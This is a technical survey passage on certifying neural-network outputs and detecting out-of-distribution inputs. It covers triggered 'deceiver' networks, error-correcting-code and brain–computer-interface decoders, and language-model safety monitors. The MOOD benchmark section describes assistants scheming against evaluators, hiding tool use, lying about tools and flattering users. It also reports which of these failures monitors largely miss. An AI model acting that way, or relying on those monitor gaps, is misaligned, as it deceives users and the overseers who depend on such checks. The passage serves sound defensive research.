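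The size of a certificate depends on the class of functions. Suppose the inputs are the integers from 0 to 1,000 and each function in the class labels every number from some cut-off upwards as valid. If the true cut-off is 500, a certificate needs only two examples, 499 labelled invalid and 500 labelled valid. If the class also includes functions that make one exception to this rule, the certificate must contain all 1,001 inputs, because any untested number could be the exception.

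Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that one extra gate does the same to threshold circuits. These are networks of gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, the gate

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

responds only to the input 101. A large positive or negative weight from this gate to the output gate forces a wrong answer on 101 and leaves every other answer unchanged. The same trick works for any input, and each altered circuit, or deceiver, errs in a different place. One example can therefore rule out only one deceiver.

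With n input bits there are 2^n deceivers, so the certificate must contain all 2^n inputs, or about a billion for n = 30. This holds for every function the smaller circuits can compute, if those circuits have depth at least two. Before the extra gate was added, some of these functions had short certificates, which we can prove by a halving argument. At each step, we choose an input on which the remaining functions disagree and keep the smaller group. Each step at least halves the class, so a class of 2^100 functions is reduced to a single function after at most 100 examples.

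The transformer version needs one more attention head in the last layer and six more numbers in the vector passed between layers. The extra head checks whether the input matches a chosen pattern, and two of the six numbers carry the result to the output. The theorem covers transformers with limited numerical precision and a simplified form of attention in which each position averages only the highest-scoring positions. It doesn't cover ordinary softmax attention, which would need a separate proof.

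Tolerating a few mistakes doesn't make certificates much smaller. With 30 input bits and up to 1,000 mistakes allowed, a certificate still needs at least 2^19 examples, or about 524,000. Allowing a 1% error rate makes much smaller certificates possible, but it permits nearly 11 million mistakes across all inputs.

### Deceivers in trained transformers

The deceivers in the proof have a deliberately inserted trigger. Someone who tampered with a network could install such a trigger, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces deceivers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. After all the models had passed training and validation checks without an error, they tested them on a large set of correct sums and sums with one wrong bit.

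| Bits per number | Models with test errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

The errors were rare and scattered. At 10 bits, no two of the ten faulty models failed on the same input. Someone who knew where the errors were could expose all ten models with ten examples, but a random sample would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models had no errors in common. Testing only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest bits made detection easier, but one 12-bit model had no errors in that subset.

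The experiment gives some support to the worst-case picture, since real training did produce models whose errors hardly overlapped. These models were also far more accurate than any detector of false text has been. Most made no test errors, and the typical faulty 12-bit model failed on about one test input in four million. Random testing works well for an engineer who needs only a low average error rate. If a model gets all 300 of 300 random examples right, its error rate on inputs from the same source is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever its architecture. But such a test provides little information about rare inputs that an adversary might look for.

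The theorem also applies only to certificates made of inputs and their correct outputs, so it doesn't cover interval bounds, which use a network's weights. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest that a trusted verifier could supply counterexamples, or that access to a model's intermediate computations could help testers choose their inputs. They leave open whether training favours functions that are easier to certify than the worst case.

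## Decoders for error-correcting codes and brain signals

A detector of invalid text has to learn from examples what counts as valid. Error-correcting codes don't require this because engineers define the set of valid outputs before anyone trains a network, and a short calculation can check exactly whether any output is valid. No such test exists for brain–computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a cursor, wheelchair or robotic arm.

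### Codewords, parity checks and the syndrome

A transmitter protects a message from noise by adding redundant bits. The (7,4) Hamming code turns a four-bit message into a seven-bit codeword. The first four bits are the message, and the last three are chosen so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

- bits 1, 2, 4 and 5;
- bits 1, 3, 4 and 6;
- bits 2, 3, 4 and 7.

The message 1011, for example, becomes 1011010. Only 16 of the 128 seven-bit words pass all three parity checks. The syndrome has a 0 for each check that a word passes and a 1 for each that it fails, so a word is a codeword exactly when its syndrome is 000.

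If noise flips the third bit, the receiver gets 1001010, whose syndrome is 011. Only bit 3 belongs to the second and third groups but not the first, so the receiver flips it back. Because every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, the receiver can correct any single error.

The same calculation can test a neural decoder's output. It detects all 112 invalid words, regardless of which network produced them or how unfamiliar the received signal was. It never rejects a correct output and requires no threshold.

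However, a wrong codeword still passes the check. If the transmitter sends 0000000 and noise flips the first two bits, the receiver gets 1100000. The syndrome is 011, so the receiver flips the third bit and gets 1110000, a valid codeword with the wrong message. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 1%, two or more bits flip in about 0.2% of transmissions, and this correction rule always produces a wrong codeword in those cases.

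Lugosch and Gross (2018), in *Learning from the Syndrome*, point out that a decoder could pass every parity check by ignoring the signal and outputting random codewords. In their experiments, they trained some networks only to pass the parity checks, using noisy copies of the all-zeros codeword. In some runs, the network learned to output a valid but incorrect codeword and decoded nearly every block incorrectly. Training on random codewords prevented this.

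### What a checksum adds

A checksum is a set of extra bits that the transmitter computes from the message before encoding it. In the Hamming code, the fourth message bit could record whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. Only eight of the 16 codewords are then valid. The wrong codeword 1110000 fails the check because its first three bits contain three 1s but its fourth bit is 0. This checksum detects 12 of the 21 possible double errors, but the code then carries three bits of information instead of four.

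Longer checksums detect more errors. A wrong codeword picked at random passes an r-bit checksum with probability 2^−r, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits. Real errors may not be random, though. A broken network that always outputs zeros would pass both the parity checks and this kind of checksum, because the correct checksum of an all-zeros message is also zero.

### How a network recovers the message

In the standard model, the transmitter sends +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the receiver measures y, the log-likelihood ratio for that bit is 2y/σ², so values near zero are weak evidence either way. In an example from Lugosch and Gross, the transmitter sends the all-zeros codeword and the receiver measures

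1.67, 1.42, −0.03, 1.03, 0.88, 1.98, 0.44.

Only the third value has the wrong sign. Belief propagation, a classical algorithm, corrects it by passing messages between bits and checks. In a common simplified version, each check sends a bit the value implied by the other bits in that check, with a strength equal to the smallest magnitude among their values. The second check contains bits 1, 3, 4 and 6. The values for bits 1, 4 and 6 are all positive and the smallest is 1.03, so the check sends +1.03 to bit 3. The third check sends +0.44. The new total for bit 3 is −0.03 + 1.03 + 0.44 = 1.44, which correctly indicates a 0.

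Belief propagation can make errors when two bits share more than one check, because it can count the same evidence twice when messages travel around a loop. Neural belief propagation turns each round of messages into network layers and learns a weight for each message to reduce this effect. The code's structure is built into the network, so training on the all-zeros codeword is enough when the loss compares the output with the correct codeword.

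General-purpose networks have to learn the code as well. Lugosch and Gross cite a 1991 study in which a fully connected network failed on Hamming codewords that were absent from its training data. *Adaptive Learned Belief Propagation for Decoding Error-Correcting Codes* (Tasdighi and Yousefi, 2025) reports that even the structured approach generalises poorly for the long codes that optical fibre needs to reach one bit error in 10^15. One of the paper's remedies is to run several decoders with different weights in parallel and use the syndrome to choose between them.

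### Generalisation bounds for neural belief propagation

The syndrome tests a single output but doesn't limit how often a decoder will be wrong. Adiga, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Belief Propagation Decoders*, bound the average instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bit error rate on new signals exceeds the rate on the training data by at most

12 × √[(nd²T + 1)(T + 1) × L / m] + √[log(1/δ) / (2m)] + 4/m,

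where L = log(8wbd√(mn)). Here n is the length of the codeword, d is the number of checks on each bit, T is the number of rounds of message passing and m is the number of training examples. The weights cannot exceed w in size, and the log-likelihood ratios cannot exceed b.

This result applies only to this architecture because the proof relies on most possible connections in the network being absent. Each bit exchanges messages only with its own checks, which leaves fewer weights to learn. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders* later gave a similar bound for a transformer decoder by relating its bit errors to its errors in estimating the noise.

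The bound is far too loose to certify a real decoder. Adiga and colleagues illustrate it with n = 100, d = 10, T = 10 and a million training examples. If w = 1 and b = 10, the formula gives about 50, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the bound below 1 would take about three billion examples, and bringing it down to 0.01 would take about 4 × 10^13. The formula describes the trends better than the size of the gap. In experiments with codes of 155 and 310 bits, the measured gap generally shrank as the training set grew and increased roughly in proportion to T.

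The assumptions about noise matter more for OOD detection. The theorem requires the training and test signals to be drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the noise to affect each bit separately. A second version drops the limit on the log-likelihood ratios by adding the probability that one of them exceeds b, which Adiga and colleagues calculate for Gaussian noise. Neither version covers a receiver that is trained on Gaussian noise and then exposed to bursts of interference from another device. In that case, the syndrome would still detect every invalid output, but more of the valid outputs might be wrong.

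### Decoders outside their training conditions

A change in the amount of noise can be harmless. In the simulations in *Doing More With Less* (2025), decoders trained at a single signal-to-noise ratio worked well at all the others. Training on some deliberately unrealistic error patterns even produced better decoders than training on realistic ones. Changes in the kind of noise can be more harmful. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) studies worst-case departures from Gaussian noise, using a gradient-based search to find small changes to the received signal that cause errors.

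Codes for quantum computers provide a clearer example of failure. Measuring the qubits that store the data would destroy the information, so the computer measures parity checks on them instead. The decoder takes the results, called the syndrome, and estimates whether errors have flipped the stored value. *A Code-Agnostic Graph Neural Network Decoder from the Detection Error Model* (Astolfi and Pupillo, 2026) presents POLYMECHANON, a network for this task. Its input is a graph that links each possible fault to the checks it triggers and the stored values it flips, and gives the fault's probability. The same design can therefore be trained for many codes.

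They trained one version on 15 codes at once. It beat a standard classical algorithm, uncorrelated matching, on the simpler codes in its training set. On two moderately sized codes outside that set, it made about half as many errors as the classical algorithm. Its accuracy fell as the graphs of new codes grew beyond the largest one in training, and training on more codes or adding parameters did not remove this limit in their tests.

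Models trained on a single code had the same difficulty. One decoder was trained on a distance-9 surface code, which stores one logical qubit in 81 physical qubits. On the distance-11 code, which uses 121 physical qubits, it did 3.7 times worse than uncorrelated matching. After retraining on the larger code, it did 5% to 8% better than matching at the higher noise levels.

The 15-code model had trained on a simplified kind of noise, and it failed completely when Astolfi and Pupillo also simulated faults in the quantum gates, even on a small code whose graph was well within the trained range of sizes. They attribute the failure to fault probabilities lower than any in training and to a graph with many more connections. An engineer could check for both kinds of mismatch before decoding, because the input includes the size of the graph and the fault probabilities. The check would not reveal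 that the real hardware behaves differently from the noise model.

The syndrome cannot show whether this decoder's answer is correct, because any syndrome can come from faults that flip the stored value or from faults that leave it unchanged. Astolfi and Pupillo therefore use the network's confidence to decide which answers to reject. For surface codes, rejecting answers with less than 99% confidence cut the error rate among the rest by a factor of 14 to 40. The decoder kept 67% of its answers at distance 3 and 99.6% at distance 9. These results were measured under particular noise models and do not guarantee anything about a larger code.

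### Unfamiliar brain activity

A common kind of brain–computer interface records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while the user imagines a movement. A classifier then identifies which of a few movements the user imagined. If the user imagines something else, or is distracted by a noise, the classifier still outputs a command from its list.

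Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, tested whether detectors can recognise such cases. They trained a convolutional network for each person on three of four kinds of activity, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and used the fourth as OOD data, leaving out each kind in turn. The table gives the median AUROC for seven detectors on three datasets. People in the second dataset made the movements instead of imagining them.

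| Detector | 9 people, imagined | 12 people, executed | 62 people, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Density of features (DDU) | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| Distance to class centres (DUQ) | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |

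Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly, here 50 times, with random units switched off, and flags the input if the averaged prediction is uncertain. A deep ensemble applies the same test to the averaged prediction of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout did best overall, but on the first dataset it still ranked a random pair of signals wrongly about 40% of the time.

Mulder and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise in EEG, which leaves the network uncertain about familiar activity too. Detection worked better for people whose familiar movements the network could classify well. With Monte Carlo dropout on the largest dataset, the rank correlation between detection and classification performance was 0.83. Methods from image recognition did not transfer reliably. Clipping unusually high activations, which can help with photographs, barely helped here because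 familiar signals often produced higher activations than unfamiliar ones.

An interface in daily use also has to recognise when the user is resting. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Asynchronous Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interfaces*, first use one network to separate rest from activity, which it did with about 80% accuracy. Their detector, TempDens, then examines the active periods. It adds the energy score, a measure of distance from the training features, and a measure of how abruptly the features change,

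‖f_t − 2f_(t−1) + f_(t−2)‖,

where f_t is the feature vector for the two-second window ending at step t. If the features move steadily in one direction, this is zero. A sudden jump makes it large.

With left- and right-hand movements as the ID data, TempDens had an average AUROC of 0.699 across nine people, compared with 0.504 for softmax confidence. TempDens's results for individual people ranged from 0.506, practically chance, to 0.920. On a second dataset, with only four people, its average was 0.857. Liu and colleagues replayed existing recordings and used other imagined movements as OOD data, so the results don't show how well TempDens would handle distraction, strong emotion or a loose electrode.

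### Signals that drift between sessions

Electrodes implanted in the brain give a clearer signal, but it changes over time because the electrodes shift and pick up different neurons from one session to the next. In *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in seven sets of recordings from monkeys, using decoders trained in one session to predict hand, cursor or gaze positions in others. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average position.

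An unchanged decoder had a mean R² of 0.265. In 41.9% of tests its R² was negative, meaning its predictions were worse than ones that ignored the brain signals. Zhao and colleagues adapted the first layers of the network so that its internal features for each movement direction matched those from the original session. This raised the mean R² to 0.476 and cut the share of negative results to 6.8%.

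The adaptation requires a label for each trial giving the direction the monkey was supposed to move. Matching the overall distribution of features without these labels gave a mean R² of 0.257, no better than leaving the decoder unchanged. A detector that compares only overall feature distributions might therefore detect nothing unusual after such matching, even though the decoder still confuses directions.

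Drift also undermines guarantees on false alarms. The guarantee for a conformal threshold set on Monday relies on Tuesday's signals being exchangeable with Monday's, and these recordings suggest that they often are not. Recalibrating every day would help, but it takes up the user's time and doesn't protect against changes within a session.

### Why an intention has no parity check

The Hamming code's check works because the transmitter never sends 112 of the 128 possible words, so receiving one of them reveals an error. A motor-imagery decoder with four commands has no invalid outputs to reveal a mistake. "Left" is a valid command whether the user meant left, right or nothing at all, and the decoder's only evidence of what the user meant is the signal it may have misread. The brain does not add redundant bits by a known formula, so the decoder cannot check that signal the way a Hamming decoder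 checks a received word.

Designers can add some redundancy themselves. Suppose an interface requires the user to give each command twice and acts only if the two decoded commands match. If the decoder makes independent errors 10% of the time, spread evenly over the three wrong commands, both attempts produce the same wrong command only about 0.3% of the time. But if the decoder consistently mistakes an imagined tongue movement for "left", the two decoded commands will match and the interface will act on the error. Engineers can also reject any command that would move a robotic arm beyond a safe range. This check is exact because the safe range doesn't depend on the network, but a movement within the range may still not be what the user intended.

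Certainty about an output therefore requires a definition of validity that doesn't come from the network or its training data, and it extends only to what that definition covers. A compiler can reject every program that breaks a programming language's rules, whichever language model wrote it, but it will accept a program that follows those rules and does the wrong thing. No comparable set of rules exists for determining whether a medical answer is true.

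## Measured detection in language models

Developers of language models have no exact rules for what makes a reply acceptable, so they rely on monitors that they can test but can't prove correct. The usual monitor is a guard model, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It may miss misbehaviour unlike anything in its training data. An OOD detector could help by flagging a conversation as unfamiliar even if nothing in it looks unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*.

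### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models have trained on huge safety datasets, so failures that are new to them are hard to find. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by supplying a training set that leaves out several known kinds of failure. Researchers may use only this set and a pretrained model to build a monitor. The set contains about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and 534,000 ordinary instruction-following examples.

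The missing failures appear in seven test sets. Four have unusual prompts, which cover jailbreaks, insecure code, false claims about missing or failed software tools, and tool use that the assistant hides from the user. The other three have ordinary prompts but unusual replies, in which the assistant schemes against its evaluators, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control what the user does.

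To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of the training data for each kind of failure. It usually found matches in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those matches were false positives. The models' pretraining data may still have described such failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from later training.

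### Four detectors

Feng and colleagues tested four kinds of detector:

- A guard ensemble takes the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that they disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- A perplexity detector measures how poorly a language model, fine-tuned on safe conversations, predicts the new one.
- A Mahalanobis detector measures how far the guard model's internal vector for the last token lies from its usual position.
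- An instruction-tuned model rates its own uncertainty about whether the conversation is acceptable.

The perplexity of a text with N tokens is

exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)].

If the model gives every token in a 200-token conversation a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises only to 5.3, because the average covers all 200 tokens. If 100 of them instead have a probability of 1/16, it rises to 8. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Flattering replies contained many unexpected words and were easier to detect than false claims about tools, which contained few.

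The Mahalanobis distance of a vector z is

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the average vector for safe training conversations and Σ is their covariance matrix. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a vector that is 10 above average in the first feature is at distance 10, but one that is 10 above average in the second is only at distance 1.

The combined monitor adds λ times the OOD score to the guard model's score. If λ = 0.1 and the OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance, two conversations that both have a guard score of −4 but have distances of 60 and 90 get combined scores of 2 and 5, so a threshold of 4 flags only the second. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and used no OOD data to tune it.

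### What the detectors add

The table shows recall, the share of misaligned conversations detected, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. Like a conformal threshold, each monitor's threshold is set using safe in-distribution conversations, so that the monitor flags 1% of them.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
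| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
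| Mean without the familiar set | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors raises recall from 39% to 45%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every monitor in their table catches about 91% of the time. For the seven unforeseen kinds of failure alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%. This is a slightly larger gain, but the monitor still misses most of the failures it was meant to catch, including almost all insecure code and deception about tools.

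The other two detectors did less well. The five members of the ensemble gave nearly the same scores, so the ensemble was no better than a single guard model. The instruction-tuned model's uncertainty raised the guard model's average over all eight sets to 41.2%.

The benefit depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a 0.5% false-alarm rate, adding both detectors raised the eight-set average by only 1.8 percentage points. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. An operator could also get much of the original gain by letting the guard model flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, which raised its average from 38.8% to 44.1% without any detector.

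Feng and colleagues also claim that adding OOD detection improves recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This holds for one of the two model families they tested. With Qwen2.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors averaged 36.7% recall, just ahead of the 32-billion-parameter guard model at 36.0%. With Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter monitor with both detectors averaged 34.8%, well behind the 27-billion-parameter guard model at 40.4%. Adding both detectors to that 27-billion-parameter model improved it by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the larger model.

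The Swahili conversations are translations of safe ones, and the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all of them. They did differ from its training data, but an operator with Swahili-speaking users could not use the detector. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to that data cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% and left recall unchanged. This repair is easy once the operator knows about the problem, but the 1% false-alarm rate still doesn't apply to other new kinds of harmless input.

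### More kinds of training data

A guard model trained on more kinds of failure might not need a detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding six of the seven kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the seventh. With Gemma 2 9B, recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool use, but was only 1.9% on insecure code. Mean recall over the seven kinds was about 52%, compared with 39% from adding both detectors.

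Some of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, two of which involve deception about tools. To allow for this, Feng and colleagues also trained six separate guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. For most kinds of failure, the six models together did about as well as the single model trained on all six kinds, so they concluded that diverse data does not reliably help. But the comparison favours the separate models, because each may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they may flag up to 6%.

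### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, do without harmful training examples altogether. Their method, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags text that differs from them. Three existing encoders each turn a text into a vector. Around every safe vector, T3 draws a ball just large enough to contain its k nearest safe neighbours. It then draws a similar ball around the new text, which reaches that text's k nearest neighbours among the other texts under test. For each encoder, it computes four numbers:

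- precision, which is 1 if the new text lies in any safe text's ball and 0 otherwise;
- density, which counts how many safe texts' balls contain it, divided by k times the number of safe texts;
- recall, here meaning the share of safe texts inside the new text's own ball;
- coverage, which is 1 if that ball contains any safe text and 0 otherwise.

A standard outlier detector then learns which combinations of the 12 numbers are normal for safe prompts. Two of the four measures depend on the other texts being tested, so the same prompt can get a different score in a different batch.

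The table shows how many safe prompts each method flagged at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts. The T3 results are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe data.

| Harmful texts | T3: AUROC | T3: safe prompts flagged | Best other method: safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
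| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest | 0.580 | 87.6% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

These results are excellent on some collections and poor on others. Ganguly and colleagues report a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval, but they compare T3 with a guard model that flagged 75.2% of safe prompts. Compared with Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic text, the reduction is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson.

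The harmful texts come from these collections, while the safe ones come from T3's collection of prompts to assistants. OffensEval consists of social-media posts, so T3 could do well there by detecting that a post doesn't look like a request to an assistant. The same problem affects its results in other languages. T3 was trained only on English and had an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages. A detector that flagged everything not in English would do equally well on 13 of them, and MOOD's Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili.

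Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5 when the safe and harmful replies both came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to toxic language in the replies labelled safe. To argue that T3 can handle harder cases, they cite its AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests reworded as students' questions.

### What the theory behind T3 proves

Ganguly and colleagues prove how T3's four measures behave on average. With enough safe examples, average precision on new safe text approaches 1. If 30% of harmful texts lie where safe text never occurs, average precision on harmful text approaches 0.7, and precision does not help detect the other 70%.

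Coverage can reveal a difference even when safe and harmful texts occupy the same regions in different proportions. Its average on harmful text approaches

1 − average of exp(−λkr),

where λ is the number of safe examples divided by the number of texts under test, and r is the density of safe text divided by that of harmful text. Let λk = 1, and let r be 0.5 for half of the harmful texts and 1.5 for the rest. Average coverage is then 0.585 for harmful text and 0.632 for safe text. With thousands of texts, this gap shows that the two groups differ. But the coverage of a single text is either 0 or 1, which reveals almost nothing about that text.

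Ganguly and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap, which they say ensures detection. The bound is negative as printed, so it doesn't ensure detection. With its sign reversed, the bound would be 0.119 in this example, which can't be a valid lower bound because the true gap is only 0.047. They acknowledge that their results don't supply thresholds, so they don't give a detection rate for single prompts either.

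### AP-OOD: weighing tokens instead of averaging them

The older detector that missed 92% of CNN and Daily Mail articles measured the Mahalanobis distance of an article's average token vector. Hofmann and colleagues show why averaging can fail. Suppose an in-distribution text has two tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has two at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so the detector gives them the same score.

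AP-OOD replaces the average with attention. It learns a query vector w and gives each token vector z a weight proportional to exp(β × w·z), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that match w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the in-distribution text's first token gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. For the OOD text, w·z is 0 for both tokens, so the weighted average is 0 and the two texts are easy to separate. AP-OOD uses many queries and adds up the squared differences between a text's weighted averages and those for the training data. If β is 0 and there are as many queries as dimensions, it reduces to the older detector.

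At a 5% false-alarm rate on the BBC-trained summariser, AP-OOD missed 12.9% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, while the best competing method missed 74.2%. Averaged over four OOD collections, AP-OOD missed 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the best competitor. Detection was much harder in English-to-French translation, where AP-OOD missed an average of 70.4% over eight collections, compared with 77.1% for the best competitor. It missed 94% of one set of news articles. Perplexity was the best competitor in translation, although it did poorly in summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a sentence has few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so high perplexity in a summary need not indicate a problem.

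AP-OOD also has a theoretical justification. If the weighted averages follow a Gaussian distribution, a sufficiently low value of one version of the score implies that the text's in-distribution probability is below a chosen ε. The converse need not hold, so the result doesn't guarantee that AP-OOD flags improbable texts. Low probability is also weak evidence that a long text is out-of-distribution. If a model gives each token of a 100-token article a probability of 1/8, the whole article has a probability of about 10^−90, however ordinary it is. Moreover, the result concerns the lowest score from any query, whereas AP-OOD sums the scores because that worked better in tests.

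### Putting unfamiliar activations into words

An activation oracle receives a question preceded by placeholder tokens. At those positions, the system adds another model's activation vectors to the oracle's own, after scaling them to the same length. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, which involved answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after those that produced the activations.

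The main objection to such results is that an oracle may be doing text inversion, which means recovering the text the other model was reading and answering from that. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. The text contained no clue to the person's favourite food, for example, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. The full training set raised accuracy from about 5% to 14% on open models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

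In another test, the model followed hidden instructions that it had learned to decode. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. Adding more kinds of training data usually improved the results. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that oracles generalise far beyond their training distribution, but acknowledge that they often guess wrongly and rarely express doubt because they have not learned to express it.

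*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found oracles less useful. An oracle could not reliably recognise when a model had changed its answer to please the user if the model's reasoning did not mention the user. It also could not identify what confused a model when a logic puzzle lacked key information. It did better at explaining why a model had abandoned a line of reasoning, but edits to the text suggested that it was mostly repeating nearby keywords. It also had some success on tasks closer to its training, such as choosing from a list of plausible explanations.

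An oracle may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests on Chinese models that lie about censored topics. The oracle, a Qwen-family model, could already supply the censored facts, so a correct answer didn't prove that it had read the activations. In fact, it answered more readily without any activations. The post is still optimistic about the approach and recommends training on models' reasoning and training for calibration, so that stated confidence matches accuracy. The revised training method in *building better activation oracles*, which includes text written by the model under study, brought only "marginal" gains in capability.

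In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one network describes an activation and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. This provides a partial check on the description. A large error indicates that the description left something out, but a description can include false details even when the error is small. For example, the check won't detect an invented king if naming a particular king leads to nearly the same rebuilt activation as naming only his dynasty.

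### How confident should an oracle be?

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence when it names a secret word. The tests used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal on any of the four oracles.

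The best method requires a list of possible answers. The oracle scores each candidate, and the confidence in an answer depends on how its score compares with the others. The method improved accuracy on every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. But it can only choose from the list, so if the true word is missing and the scores are scaled to add up to 1, a wrong word may still get a high share, as with softmax confidence.

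An auditor who has a set of answers already marked right or wrong can instead use them to rescale the probability that the oracle assigns to its own answer. Torrielli found that this works as well as generating 20 answers and comparing them, with a twentieth of the computation. The rescaling depends on the marked answers, so it isn't guaranteed to work for a model that hides a different kind of secret.

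### From known failures to new ones

These measurements help in choosing between monitors. On Gemma 2 9B, adding both detectors raised recall on six of MOOD's seven unforeseen kinds of failure and lowered it only slightly on the seventh, at the same false-alarm rate. The figures are also fairly precise estimates for further conversations of the same kind. The combined monitor caught 51.4% of 1,006 scheming conversations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 55%.

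For a new kind of failure, however, the relevant sample size is seven. If an eighth kind were exchangeable with these seven, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the monitor's recall on it would be the lowest of all. An operator could therefore expect, with 87.5% probability, a recall of at least 0.6%, the combined monitor's lowest on the seven kinds. Even this weak guarantee depends on exchangeability, which is too strong an assumption because researchers chose the seven kinds from failures they already knew about.

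Hofmann and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, since most plausible OOD inputs remain untested. They add that large language models train in several phases, often on undisclosed data, so it is unclear what counts as in-distribution for these models.
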